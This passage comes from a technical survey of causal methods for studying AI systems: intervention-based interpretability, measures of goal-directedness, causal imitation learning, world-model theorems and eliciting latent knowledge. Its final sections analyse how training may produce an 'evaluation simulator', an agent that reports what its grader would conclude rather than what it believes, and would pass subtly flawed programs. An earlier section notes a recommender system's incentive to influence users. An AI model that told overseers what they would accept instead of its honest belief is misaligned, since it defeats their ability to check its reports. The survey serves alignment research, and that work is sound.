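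*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) finds that common intervention methods often move activations away from their natural distribution. This is harmless if the later layers ignore the change, but "pernicious" if it activates a pathway that the network doesn't normally use. A training objective that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones reduces the risk. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) adds that in a real network, nobody knows in advance which interventions succeed for the right reason. Setting d to 1 does change the output, so the interventional claim is true, but this doesn't show that the network normally works this way.

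### The non-linear representation dilemma

Researchers could use a more flexible map than a rotation, as long as it is invertible. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task will match any network that satisfies five conditions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
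- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough units, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network gives the correct answer on every input.

Under these conditions, the map itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. Since the activations preserve the whole input, the map can compute B₁ from them and store it in one coordinate. When a researcher swaps in another value of B₁, the new combination of coordinates may be one that no input produces. We can then choose which activations this combination represents, and the proof uses ones that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer.

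Their experiments compare linear maps with maps that are neural networks. One set tests a network with three hidden layers of 16 units on hierarchical equality. The other tests Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, which complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi. The algorithm for this task has one inner variable, which records whether the person introduced first is the giver.

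| Network and algorithm | Linear map | Non-linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Small trained network, B₁ and B₂ | Accuracy falls substantially in the third layer | Nearly perfect in every layer |
| Small untrained network, B₁ and B₂ | Lower than with the most complex map | Over 80% |
| Small trained network, an algorithm that copies the first object | About 50% | About 50% |
| Untrained Pythia models, names seen while fitting the map | Far from perfect | 100% |
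| Untrained Pythia with 410 million parameters, new names | No alignment found | No alignment found |
| Trained Pythia with 410 million parameters, new names | Fairly high | Perfect |

The untrained networks can't do the tasks, so the theorem doesn't cover them, but the maps still made them appear to implement the algorithms. The largest Pythia model began to learn its task only after about 3,000 training steps, but with an eight-layer map its interchange intervention accuracy was nearly perfect at every stage, including before training. Linear maps followed the model's real performance more closely, although their accuracy was sometimes higher than the model's.

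The algorithm that copies the first object shows that a map can exist without being easy to learn. The non-linear map scored over 99 per cent on its training data when trained on 1,000 examples, but no more than 55 per cent when trained on 1.28 million. Sutter and colleagues attribute the drop to the map's limited capacity.

Linear maps may miss variables that a network encodes non-linearly, but with unrestricted maps, researchers can find almost any algorithm. Probes raised a similar problem, because a complex probe may learn to compute a variable that the network never uses. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate over probes never produced an agreed rule for balancing accuracy against complexity. Researchers who use patching instead of probing still lack such a rule.

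### What a flexible map changes

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that shows how the choice of variables can change a causal conclusion. The circuit does the hierarchical equality task with two inner variables. D₁ records whether the first pair of inputs matches, and D₂ computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. The output copies D₂, so changing D₁ alone does not affect the output.

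We now define B₁ as D₁, and B₂ as whether D₁ and D₂ are equal. With these definitions, the circuit matches the two-step algorithm exactly, and B₁ affects the output. This is possible because an intervention on B₁ must leave B₂ unchanged. To set B₁ to "no match", we have to fix D₁ and also rewrite the function for D₂ so that it returns "yes" exactly when the second pair doesn't match.

The two descriptions have the same states but differ in what counts as changing one variable. The interventional reading is therefore justified for a network's own activations, but a claim such as "B₁ affects the answer" also depends on the map that defines B₁. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this map need not be unique, even when the network and algorithm are fixed.

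Geiger, Harding and Icard compare Sutter and colleagues' theorem with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle, who claimed that on a naive definition almost any physical system implements any computation. They accept the result and hold that a network implements every algorithm we can find in it with an invertible map, in the minimal sense that we can use the map to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they argue that most of these algorithms don't explain the network's behaviour well, because a good explanation should also predict what happens with new inputs.

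If the two-step algorithm explains how a child does the task with shapes and faces, we should expect the child to succeed with arrows too, after learning to tell up from down. Huang and colleagues studied language models on tasks such as judging whether a price lies between two numbers. Variables located with linear maps helped predict how the models would behave when the prompts changed, for example from Canadian dollars to Turkish lira.

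This is an argument for simple maps, but not always linear ones. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols store them non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly, and they expect the right restriction on the maps to vary with the system and the task.

Sutter and colleagues also think generalization should play a crucial role. Only the trained network passed their test with new names, which used the same kind of intervention as the test with familiar names.

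## Inferring goals from behaviour

Knowing the algorithm a network uses to compute its output does not necessarily reveal the network's goals. Researchers can also infer a system's goals from its behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with records of an expert's actions and looks for a reward function that explains them. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the problem to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who argued in 2000 that a reward function often describes behaviour more compactly than a policy does.

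### The maximum-causal-entropy method

Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward function under which the expert beats every other policy by a margin. A later method by Brian Ziebart allows for an expert who makes mistakes. The researcher lists features f₁, …, fₙ that the expert may care about, and finds the most random policy that gives every feature the same average value as the expert's behaviour does. For a single decision d in situation s, this policy has the form

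π(d | s) ∝ exp(E[w₁f₁ + … + wₙfₙ | d, s]).

The researcher interprets the weights w₁, …, wₙ as the expert's reward for each feature. Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. If the only feature is 1 when the mouse gets the cheese and 0 otherwise, the weight w must satisfy eʷ / (eʷ + 1) = 0.8, so w = log 4, or about 1.39.

The method measures randomness by *causal entropy*, the average uncertainty about each decision given what the agent has observed by then. "Causal" refers to the order of observations and decisions in time, and calculating the entropy of a known policy requires no intervention. But the expectation in the formula concerns what will happen if the agent chooses d, so it matters whether the conditioning bar means that someone sets d or observes it.

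### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask to what extent a system pursues a goal. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, is how much better we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

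For each expected utility that some policy can attain, they take the most random policy that attains it. In a Markov decision process, these policies form a family with a single rationality parameter β. At β = 0 the policy is completely random. As β increases it approaches the best policy for U, and as β becomes more negative it approaches the worst. The score of a policy π is

MEG_U(π) = max E_π[ Σ (log π*(D | Pa_D) − log(1/n_D)) ],

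where the maximum is over policies π* in the family, the sum is over decisions D, and n_D is the number of options at D.

Let the mouse's utility be 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For the mouse that succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the best predictor has β = log 2 and assigns success a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess has log ½ = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69. A mouse that always avoids it also scores 0.69, because β can be negative.

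Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, since halving β gives the same policy. If we put the utility function directly into the maximum-causal-entropy formula, doubling it would raise the perfect mouse's average log-probability from −0.13 to −0.018, although both functions describe the same preferences.

If the utility function is unknown, the measure takes the highest score over a class of candidates, such as all functions of a chosen variable. If utility can depend on the system's own actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because some candidate utility function rewards exactly what it does. If the researcher leaves out the variable the system pursues, the score may be misleadingly low.

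MacDermott and colleagues also prove that a system has no goal-directedness towards a utility function it can't affect. If no decision influences the utility, every policy obtains the same expected utility. The family therefore contains only the most random policy, which guesses uniformly at random, and the score is 0.

### Goal-directedness on a cliff

The experiments use a 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along the top row. The agent starts in the top left corner and aims for the top right, while wind sometimes pushes it towards the cliff. It earns 10 in a goal square, loses 10 on the cliff and loses 1 elsewhere.

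In one experiment, the agent followed a good policy but acted at random with probability ε. At ε = 0.1, its score was 2.4 for the real reward function and 26.1 for the best one that a neural network found. At ε = 0.5 the scores were 0.20 and 2.9, and at ε = 0.9 both were below 0.1. The real reward function may predict these policies poorly because they make serious mistakes as readily as minor ones, whereas the policies in the family avoid serious mistakes more strongly than minor ones.

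In the other experiment, the agent followed an optimal policy and the goal region grew from one square to four.

| Goal squares | Score for the real reward function | Score for the best one found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

As the goal gets easier to reach, success generally becomes weaker evidence that the agent is trying to reach it. But the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, so a reward function that covers only those squares still predicts its behaviour well. In the first row, the search found a reward function that did slightly worse than the real one, which can happen because the algorithm guarantees only a lower bound.

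### What the measure needs to know

MacDermott and colleagues note that their algorithms need no explicit causal model, "and so we do not have to worry about hidden confounders". However, the algorithms need to be able to run different policies in the environment. At each step, the algorithm compares the utility that the system obtains with the utility that a candidate policy would obtain, and adjusts β in proportion to the difference. Records of the system are enough to calculate the first utility, but the second depends on a policy that the system may never have followed.

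Under the policy reading, the distributions P_π determine everything in the definition, namely expected utility, causal entropy and the average log-probability. Two models that agree on these distributions therefore give every policy the same score. But the researchers can ignore hidden confounders only because they run the policies themselves, and they acknowledge that observational data alone are not enough to calculate the measure.

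To see what goes wrong with observational data, suppose 80 per cent of days are hot. A greenhouse vent opens on every hot day and no others, and an ice-cream stand across the road sells out on exactly the same days. In symbols, a hidden cause C is 1 with probability 0.8, and the action A and the outcome Y are both set equal to C.

An analyst without temperature records sees that the stand sells out whenever the vent is open and never when it is closed. If the analyst treats these conditional probabilities as the vent's effects, a policy that opens the vent with probability p appears to produce a sell-out with probability p. The vent then looks just like the mouse that gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time.

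| How the analyst evaluates the vent | Sell-out if open | Sell-out if closed | Goal-directedness towards selling out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional probabilities | 1 | 0 | 0.19 |
| Someone sets the vent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The correct score is 0, because the vent has no effect on the ice cream. Suppose instead that people buy ice cream only when the open vent blows hot air at them. The records would be identical, but the vent would cause the sell-outs, and 0.19 would be correct. The factorization reading is therefore too weak to distinguish the two cases.

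Adding the temperature to the records would not distinguish the two cases. In both, the vent is open on every hot day and closed on every cool one, so the records include no cool day with the vent open. The scores remain 0 and 0.19 even when temperature is included as something the vent responds to. Distinguishing the cases requires opening the vent on a cool day or knowing how the stand gets its customers.

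### Discovering agents by changing their environment

The vent might also have a high score by accident. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but would not adapt if the pipe were wider. The paper defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects.

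Their model gives each ordinary variable a *mechanism variable*, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on its parents. In their example, a mouse on ice chooses left or right. It moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left with probability 0.3. If the experimenters make the ice so slippery that the mouse moves as intended with probability 0.25, these probabilities swap. A mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice should switch to left.

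The method has two stages:

1. **Finding the links.** The experimenters hold all but two variables fixed, change one of the two and see whether the other responds. They do this for mechanisms as well as ordinary variables.
2. **Finding decisions and utilities.** They cut some of the links and repeat the test. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, it stops adapting altogether. A variable whose mechanism adapts for the sake of its effects is a decision, and the variable that it ultimately adapts to is a utility.

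Kenton and colleagues prove that this method recovers the correct influence diagram under five assumptions. These require, among other things, that agents respond optimally to every change and that experimenters can give each variable any deterministic dependence on its parents. The method fails when two agents share a utility function, as a person and a helpful robot might, because it treats them as one agent.

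Knowing an agent's policy and the results of alternative policies is not enough to identify its goal. Suppose a clockwork mouse always turns right, and a real mouse that wants the cheese also always turns right in the original environment. The two mice have the same policy, and any other policy would have the same results for both, so both score 0.69 on MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness. But if the experimenters move the cheese to the left and give the mice time to learn, only the real mouse changes direction. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their score applies only to the distribution on which they measure it, and suggest that interventions like this might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

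They also criticize the earlier method for depending on which variables the modeller labels as mechanisms. Suppose the mouse sees the cheese and moves towards it. The method finds an agent if the modeller treats the position of the cheese as a mechanism, but not if the modeller treats it as an ordinary variable, although the causal structure is the same.

Without experiments, an observer can't distinguish the two mice as long as the cheese stays on the right. Even if the cheese moves, the records may be misleading. A child might place the cheese each morning and then set the clockwork mouse to turn towards it. The mouse would always turn towards the cheese in the records, but it would go the wrong way if someone else moved the cheese without telling the child. Kenton and colleagues would count the child and the mouse together as an agent, just as they count a thermostat together with its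 designers but not the thermostat alone. They assume access to experimental data and leave discovery from observations to future work.

Their experiments can also correct an existing influence diagram. Kenton and colleagues examine a design that Everitt and colleagues suggested, in which a recommender system aims for *predicted* clicks instead of actual ones. The diagram has no path from the system's recommendations through the user's opinions to its utility, so the system appears to have no incentive to influence those opinions. But if the designers trained the click predictor on past users, a change in how users react to posts would change the predictions and therefore the recommendations. The system would then be adapting to how it can influence people. The incentive tests are reliable only if mechanisms other than the agent's decision rules don't respond to each other in this way.

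### Imitating a driver without seeing the tail lights

A designer who can't infer an expert's goal might copy the expert's behaviour instead. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) show how a perfect copy can fail. They imagine a learner that studies human drivers in drone footage that doesn't show the tail lights of the car in front.

Bareinboim and colleagues give a simple version. The car in front brakes half the time. The driver sees its tail lights and accelerates exactly when it isn't braking, which always keeps a good distance. In the footage, the driver accelerates half the time. A learner that copies this frequency accelerates at random and keeps a good distance only half the time.

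Inverse reinforcement learning does no better here. In the footage, the distance is always good, whether or not the driver accelerates. A learner that uses these conditional probabilities gives every policy a value of 1, so any of them appears to match the driver. If it selects the policy of always accelerating, that policy's actual value is 0.5.

The same method can beat the expert when there is no confounding. Suppose accelerating always produces a good distance, but the expert driver accelerates only 90 per cent of the time because of occasional errors. A learner that knows only that a good distance is better than a bad one can work out that it should always accelerate. It then scores 1, compared with 0.9 for both the driver and a perfect copy of the driver.

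Confounding can also hide a goal. The driver who watches the tail lights behaves perfectly, and so should score 0.69 for pursuing a good distance. But an analyst who uses the conditional probabilities from the footage finds that the action makes no difference and gives a score of 0. Forcing the car to accelerate or not, regardless of the tail lights, doesn't correct the error, because the distance is then good half the time either way. The analyst has to compare policies that can respond to the tail lights. The policy reading includes these, because it covers policies that use everything the agent observes, even what the analyst can't see.

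### When copying works

Zhang and colleagues give an exact test for one decision X and an unobserved reward Y, given a causal graph that marks possible hidden common causes. The learner can match the expert's distribution of rewards in every model with that graph if and only if some set Z of variables that it can use d-separates X from Y after the arrows out of X are removed. If such a set exists, the learner chooses X with the expert's probabilities P(x | z). No such set exists for the driver in the footage, because the tail lights affect both the action and the reward.

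One way to prove that copying the expert is impossible in a given case, used by Zhang and colleagues, is to find two models with the same graph and the same observed distribution, but no single policy that matches the expert in both. The graph has to come from outside the records. For example, the footage of the car would be the same if keeping a good distance required no skill, and in that case a learner that accelerated at random would do as well as the driver.

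Using more information can make an imitator worse. In one driving simulation, the tail lights affect the reward only through the driver's action. The records also show whether a car on the left is braking. This braking depends on both the tail lights and the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. The braking is therefore a collider, and using it makes the driver's action correlate with the weather. An imitator that used only the speed of the car in front almost exactly matched the driver's distribution of rewards, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.0018. When the imitator also used the braking, the difference rose to 0.2937.

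If the test fails, the probabilities in the records may still allow imitation. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, an expert succeeds 82 per cent of the time for reasons that depend on a hidden variable. The learner can't reproduce those reasons, but it can work out from the records and the graph that always choosing one action also succeeds 82 per cent of the time.

When a task involves several decisions, a later action can make up for an earlier one that the learner can't copy. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which the learner ignores its first action when choosing its second, so mistakes in the first never affect the reward.

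*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) applies these ideas to longer tasks. In one, a simulated ant robot walks through a maze. The expert sees which way the robot is facing, but the imitator has only a compass, which a hidden wind disturbs. The wind also affects how hard the goal is to reach. An imitator that uses the compass may learn to turn right when the needle points east, and then walk into walls when the wind changes. The causal graph shows that the imitator should ignore the compass and use the robot's position, joint angles and speed.

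Earlier causal methods reached 85 to 89 per cent of the expert's performance in a medium-sized maze, but only 13 to 71 per cent in a large one. The new methods averaged about 90 per cent of the expert's success rate across all tasks, while methods that ignored the causal structure almost never succeeded. The experimenters designed the confounding and knew the causal graph, but someone working with real recordings might not know it.

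Some causes hidden from the imitator are also hidden from the expert. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) treats these as noise in the demonstrations, separate from variables that only the expert sees. It uses the earlier part of each trajectory as an *instrument*, a source of variation in what the imitator observes that is unrelated to the present noise. This again requires the causal assumption that noise from the earlier part doesn't carry over into the present.

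### Many rewards for one policy

Even complete causal knowledge doesn't determine an expert's reward function. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that even unlimited data of several kinds, including demonstrations and comparisons between trajectories, is consistent with more than one reward function.

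For experts who follow a maximum-causal-entropy policy, the alternatives have a simple form. Let Φ be any function of the state and γ the discount factor. Then the reward function

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[Φ(s′) | s, a] − Φ(s)

produces exactly the same policy as r. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits Magnac and Thesmar with the proof, in 2002, that these are essentially the only alternatives if the transition probabilities and discount factor are known.

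Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 in the garden and 0 in the kitchen. The new reward function adds 9 for going from the kitchen into the garden, subtracts 1 for each step spent staying there and subtracts 10 for going back. Someone who goes into the garden and stays gains 9, then loses 1 at every later step, for a total discounted loss of 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Someone who goes back after one step gains 9, then loses 10, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9. The changes always cancel, so nobody could tell from watching the person which reward function was correct.

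The difference matters if the environment changes. If the garden door jams, a robot that has learned the new reward function still gets the extra 9 each time it tries to go out, but no longer has anything subtracted for being in the garden, so it may push at the door forever. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes two ways to reduce this ambiguity. One is to assume a known policy whose expected reward is zero in every state. For example, if staying put always has zero reward, the new reward function is ruled out because it subtracts 1 in the garden. The other is to observe experts in several environments whose transition probabilities differ enough, which can guarantee that the learned rewards transfer to new environments even if they are not unique.

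These results also assume that the expert knows the effects of each action. Otherwise, the same behaviour could come from either a mistaken belief or an unusual goal.

If the learner sees everything the expert used to decide, it can match the expert in the same environment by copying, whichever of the possible reward functions is correct. Confounding adds a different problem, because even copying fails if a learner watching footage of a driver can't see the tail lights of the car in front. If the footage shows the tail lights, the learner can match the driver perfectly, but it still can't tell whether the driver wants to keep a good distance or just likes doing the opposite of the car in front.

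## Inferring beliefs from behaviour: world models and honest answers

To infer an agent's goals from its behaviour, we usually have to know how its actions affect the world. Conversely, if we know an agent's goals and see that it achieves them, we can infer some of what it must know. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that if an agent does well under enough changes to its environment, its choices reveal a causal model of that environment.

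One example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the new patients. To make good decisions there, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases affect symptoms.

### The robust-agents theorem

Richens and Everitt treat an agent as a map from interventions to policies. Someone tells the agent that an intervention σ has changed the environment, and the agent responds with a policy π_σ. The agent's *regret* is the expected utility of the best policy for the changed environment minus the expected utility of π_σ.

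The changes are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value v with f(v), where f doesn't depend on any other variable. For example, f can set the variable to a constant, add a fixed amount or flip a yes-or-no variable. Hiding some of the agent's observations also counts. A *mixture* applies one of several interventions at random, with known probabilities.

Suppose an agent's regret is at most δ under every mixture of local interventions. The theorem is that, for almost all influence diagrams that meet the conditions below, the agent's policies determine a model whose probabilities P′ satisfy

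|P′(vᵢ | paᵢ) − P(vᵢ | paᵢ)| ≤ γ(δ)

for the variables upstream of utility. Here γ(0) = 0, and γ(δ) grows in proportion to δ while δ is small. An agent with no regret therefore reveals the causal graph and its probabilities exactly. With some regret, the recovered graph may omit weak links. The conditions are:

- The decision affects utility directly, but affects nothing else that influences utility. Classifying an image fits this condition, but steering a car doesn't.
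- No single policy is best for every distribution of the environment.
- The model includes all common causes of its variables, although the agent need not observe them.
- Whoever recovers the model knows the list of variables and the agent's utility function.

"Almost all" excludes coincidental cases, such as a cause that changes only the spread of an outcome when utility depends only on its average. Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

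### What a choice of treatment reveals

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the proof with an agent that chooses between two treatments while an experimenter varies the chance that each will work. To add numbers, suppose an infection is either ordinary or resistant. Treatment A cures only the ordinary form and treatment B only the resistant form. The agent gets a utility of 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, and can't tell which form a patient has. If a patient has taken a certain drug, the infection is resistant with probability 0.8. The agent knows this probability, but we don't.

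We describe to the agent a ward where someone gave the drug to a share q of patients and made sure that the rest had the ordinary infection. A patient then has the resistant form with probability 0.8q, so treatment B is better once q exceeds 0.625. If we raise q from 0 and see the agent switch from A to B at 0.625, we can solve p × 0.625 = ½ to get p = 0.8.

Next, we describe a ward where someone withheld the drug in a share q of cases and made the infection resistant in the rest. Suppose the agent switches from B to A when q is about 0.714. The chance of an ordinary infection without the drug is then 0.5 / 0.714 = 0.7, so the chance of a resistant one is 0.3. Giving the drug raises the chance of a resistant infection from 0.3 to 0.8, so the drug affects the infection. The proof repeats the procedure for other variables, working back from utility to its more distant causes.

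Allowing for regret makes the switching point uncertain. An agent that may lose up to 0.04 in expected utility could switch anywhere between q = 0.6 and q = 0.65, so our estimate of p could be anything from 0.77 to 0.83.

We also have to know what the agent wants. An agent that valued curing a resistant infection three times as much as an ordinary one would also switch at 0.625 if p were 0.4. Levine notes that behaviour can't determine both the goal and the model without further assumptions.

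### What one distribution leaves open

Suppose we observe the agent from the first section, which sees coin X and guesses coin Y, under only one distribution. Its best guess is that the coins match, whichever way the causal arrow between them points, so we can't infer the arrow's direction from its guesses. We can't even infer that the coins match with probability 0.9, because any probability above one half would lead to the same guesses. We could recover the probabilities by varying the payoffs for each guess, but we still couldn't recover the arrow's direction.

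Now suppose someone turns coin X over, and the agent knows this and sees the new face. If X affects Y, then Y copies the new face, so the agent should still guess that X and Y match. If Y affects X, then X had already copied Y before it was turned over, so the agent should guess that they differ. In either case, the correct policy is right 90 per cent of the time and the other policy 10 per cent. An agent can't guarantee low regret under this intervention without knowing which variable affects the other.

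The theorem therefore needs the interventional reading, and a version for a single distribution would be false. The recovered model also captures only the effects of interventions. The unconnected coins and the xor model give the same results under every local intervention, so an agent could have no regret in either without knowing which one it was in.

### Are real changes interventions of this kind?

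Richens and Everitt give examples of changes that are naturally interventions, such as moving an object in an image, adding noise to an input or changing the starting conditions of a task. Other changes are not interventions, such as the arrival of new variables, or selection bias, as when a hospital starts admitting only severe cases. The theorem assumes that the agent can handle at least all local interventions, but not that every change it meets is an intervention.

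This condition is demanding, because an agent can fail it and still do well under every change it actually meets. If nobody ever flips X, an agent that doesn't know which coin affects the other still performs perfectly. Richens and Everitt accept this limitation and expect agents robust to fewer changes to reveal part of the causal model.

What the agent learns about a change also matters. An experimenter who sets every variable at random can produce any distribution over those variables, so a list of new distributions need not contain any causal information. Suppose the agent isn't told about the flip but sees a hundred new pairs of coins, most of them mismatched. It can then reverse its guess without knowing why. The formal definition allows agents that learn from new data in this way. Their causal knowledge may come from the new data, in which case the theorem implies only that the old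 and new data together are enough to identify the graph.

### Does the theorem assume what it proves?

An agent that chooses well when told that someone flipped X may seem to have causal knowledge by definition. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) come close to saying this in *General agents contain world models*, where they warn interpretability researchers that assuming low regret under interventions is "tantamount to assuming the agent has a causal world model to begin with".

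One reply is that the theorem's assumption concerns performance, which we can test without looking inside the agent. The theorem also shows that good choices reveal how the hidden causes of utility affect each other. This is less obvious than the objection suggests, because utility is a single quantity and good choices might seem to require knowing only how it responds to each intervention.

Levine points out that the theorem does not establish whether or how the agent represents this model internally. Richens and Everitt claim only that the policies and the model contain the same information. The procedure also assumes unlimited exact answers from the agent. Levine lists as an open problem how many experiments would be enough if each produced only a sampled action.

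The restriction on what the decision can affect excludes most control tasks. Richens and Everitt expected that it mainly simplified the proofs. In 2025, Ceriscioli and Mohan extended part of the result to decisions that affect utility through the environment.

### Recovering transition probabilities from a choice of goals

Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the agent's goal instead. The environment has finitely many states. The agent always sees the current state and can eventually get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's *depth* n is the number of steps in its longest sequence.

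An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal up to depth n, it succeeds with at least 1 − δ times the highest possible probability. The theorem is that its policy then determines an estimate P̂ of each transition probability P = P(s′ | s, a), with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

To see how this works, suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp with probability 0.3 and that the lamp resets after each press. We offer the agent a choice between two ways to succeed:

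- turn left first, then press the button 100 times and light the lamp at most k times; or
- turn right first, then press the button 100 times and light the lamp more than k times.

The agent can influence the lamp only by pressing, so its first turn is effectively a bet on the number of successes. An optimal agent turns right when k is small and switches to turning left at k = 30, the median number of successes, so we estimate the probability as 30/100.

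An agent that guarantees only half the best possible chance of success must still switch at nearly the same point, between 28 and 32, because outside this range one bet is more than twice as likely to succeed as the other. With a hundred presses, the depth is 201 and the theorem's error bound is 0.046 for an optimal agent and 0.145 for an agent that guarantees only a tenth of the best possible chance. With a thousand presses, the weaker agent's bound falls to 0.046. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if its guarantee extends to long enough goals.

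### Recovering models in an experiment

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount of training. The table gives the average error in the recovered transition probabilities.

| Training steps | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
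|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovered models were still fairly accurate, because the agents did well on average. Increasing the goal depth beyond about 50 improved accuracy little, presumably because most of the remaining error was in what the agents themselves had learned.

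These agents chose their actions by planning with an explicit model of the environment. The procedure had no access to that model, so the experiment is good evidence that the procedure works. However, the experiment does not test the more surprising claim that an agent trained without an explicit model must contain one anyway.

### Why this theorem needs less causality

The transition probabilities describe what happens when the agent chooses an action, so the policy reading is enough. The agent's success guarantees that they are the right probabilities. In the earlier log with a hidden coin, a reward followed action 1 every time, but the chance of a reward is only 0.5 when an agent sets the action. An agent that trusted the log would bet on getting more than 90 rewards in 100 attempts and would almost always lose the bet.

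The theorem doesn't show how one part of a state affects another. Richens and colleagues consider a state with two variables, X and Y, where X affects Y. An agent can plan perfectly using only the transition probabilities, which are almost always consistent with either variable affecting the other. It could therefore achieve every goal without knowing what would happen if someone else changed X. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

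A *myopic* agent, which pursues only goals that it must achieve at the next step, can be optimal without such a model. Suppose two buttons light the lamp with the same probability. An agent that always presses the left one is optimal for both "lamp on" and "lamp off", whether that probability is 0.1 or 0.9. Richens and colleagues generalize this example to prove that the policy of an optimal myopic agent implies no useful bound on any transition probability. At best, the policy shows which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely it is to succeed.

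The theorem is also limited to environments the agent fully observes. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to know about hidden variables to be equally flexible. As before, they prove that the policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

A model of how the environment works can also differ from what the agent believes. To recover the agent's beliefs, Richens and colleagues assume that it does nearly as well as possible *according to its own model*, instead of assuming that it succeeds. The same procedure then returns that model, even if it is wrong. But this version assumes from the start that the agent has a model.

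### Asking an agent what it believes

It would be simpler to ask. In 2021, Christiano, Cotra and Xu posed the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is to train an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its developers can't check. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem with influence diagrams, using three definitions:

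- An *agent* is again a map from interventions to policies. It is *robustly capable* if every one of these policies is optimal.
- An answer is *honest* if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model, given what the agent observes.
- A *training strategy* consists of a training objective, a way to collect data and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one. The objective can depend only on variables that the developers observe.

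Honesty differs from truthfulness. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman gives an honest answer that is false. Friedl and colleagues use the robust-agents theorem to show that if an agent's observations are enough to determine the truth, then above some level of capability its best guesses are always correct, so its honest answers are also true.

This suggests rewarding true answers, but someone has to judge which answers are true. Suppose an agent labels computer programs as correct or faulty, and an engineer grades its labels. An honest agent reports its own best guess, while an *evaluation simulator* reports what the engineer would conclude.

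### The impossibility theorem

Suppose the engineer makes no mistakes on any of the training distributions but would make some on at least one other. Suppose also that the training strategy is *indifferent* between agents that are robustly capable in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, it could produce any of them. Then, by the theorem, the strategy may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

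The proof compares a utility function that rewards the answer most likely to be true with one that rewards agreement with the engineer. The engineer is always right in training, so the same policies are optimal for both functions there. An agent that is optimal for agreeing with the engineer on every distribution is therefore also optimal for telling the truth in training, and an indifferent strategy may produce it. If this agent later sees 100 programs with flaws too subtle for the engineer to notice, it will call all of them correct, while an honest agent that had noticed the flaws would call them faulty.

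Friedl and colleagues define the distributions as interventions, but this proof doesn't use that. It needs only a set of situations where the two utility functions favour the same answers and another where they don't. Two causal models that give the same list of distributions for the programs, their correctness and the engineer's verdicts also give the same result, so an observational version is just as strong. Even one training distribution is enough if programs with subtle flaws have probability zero in it. The theorem becomes trivial only if training covers every situation, because then nothing is left to generalize to.

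### When the engineer makes predictable mistakes

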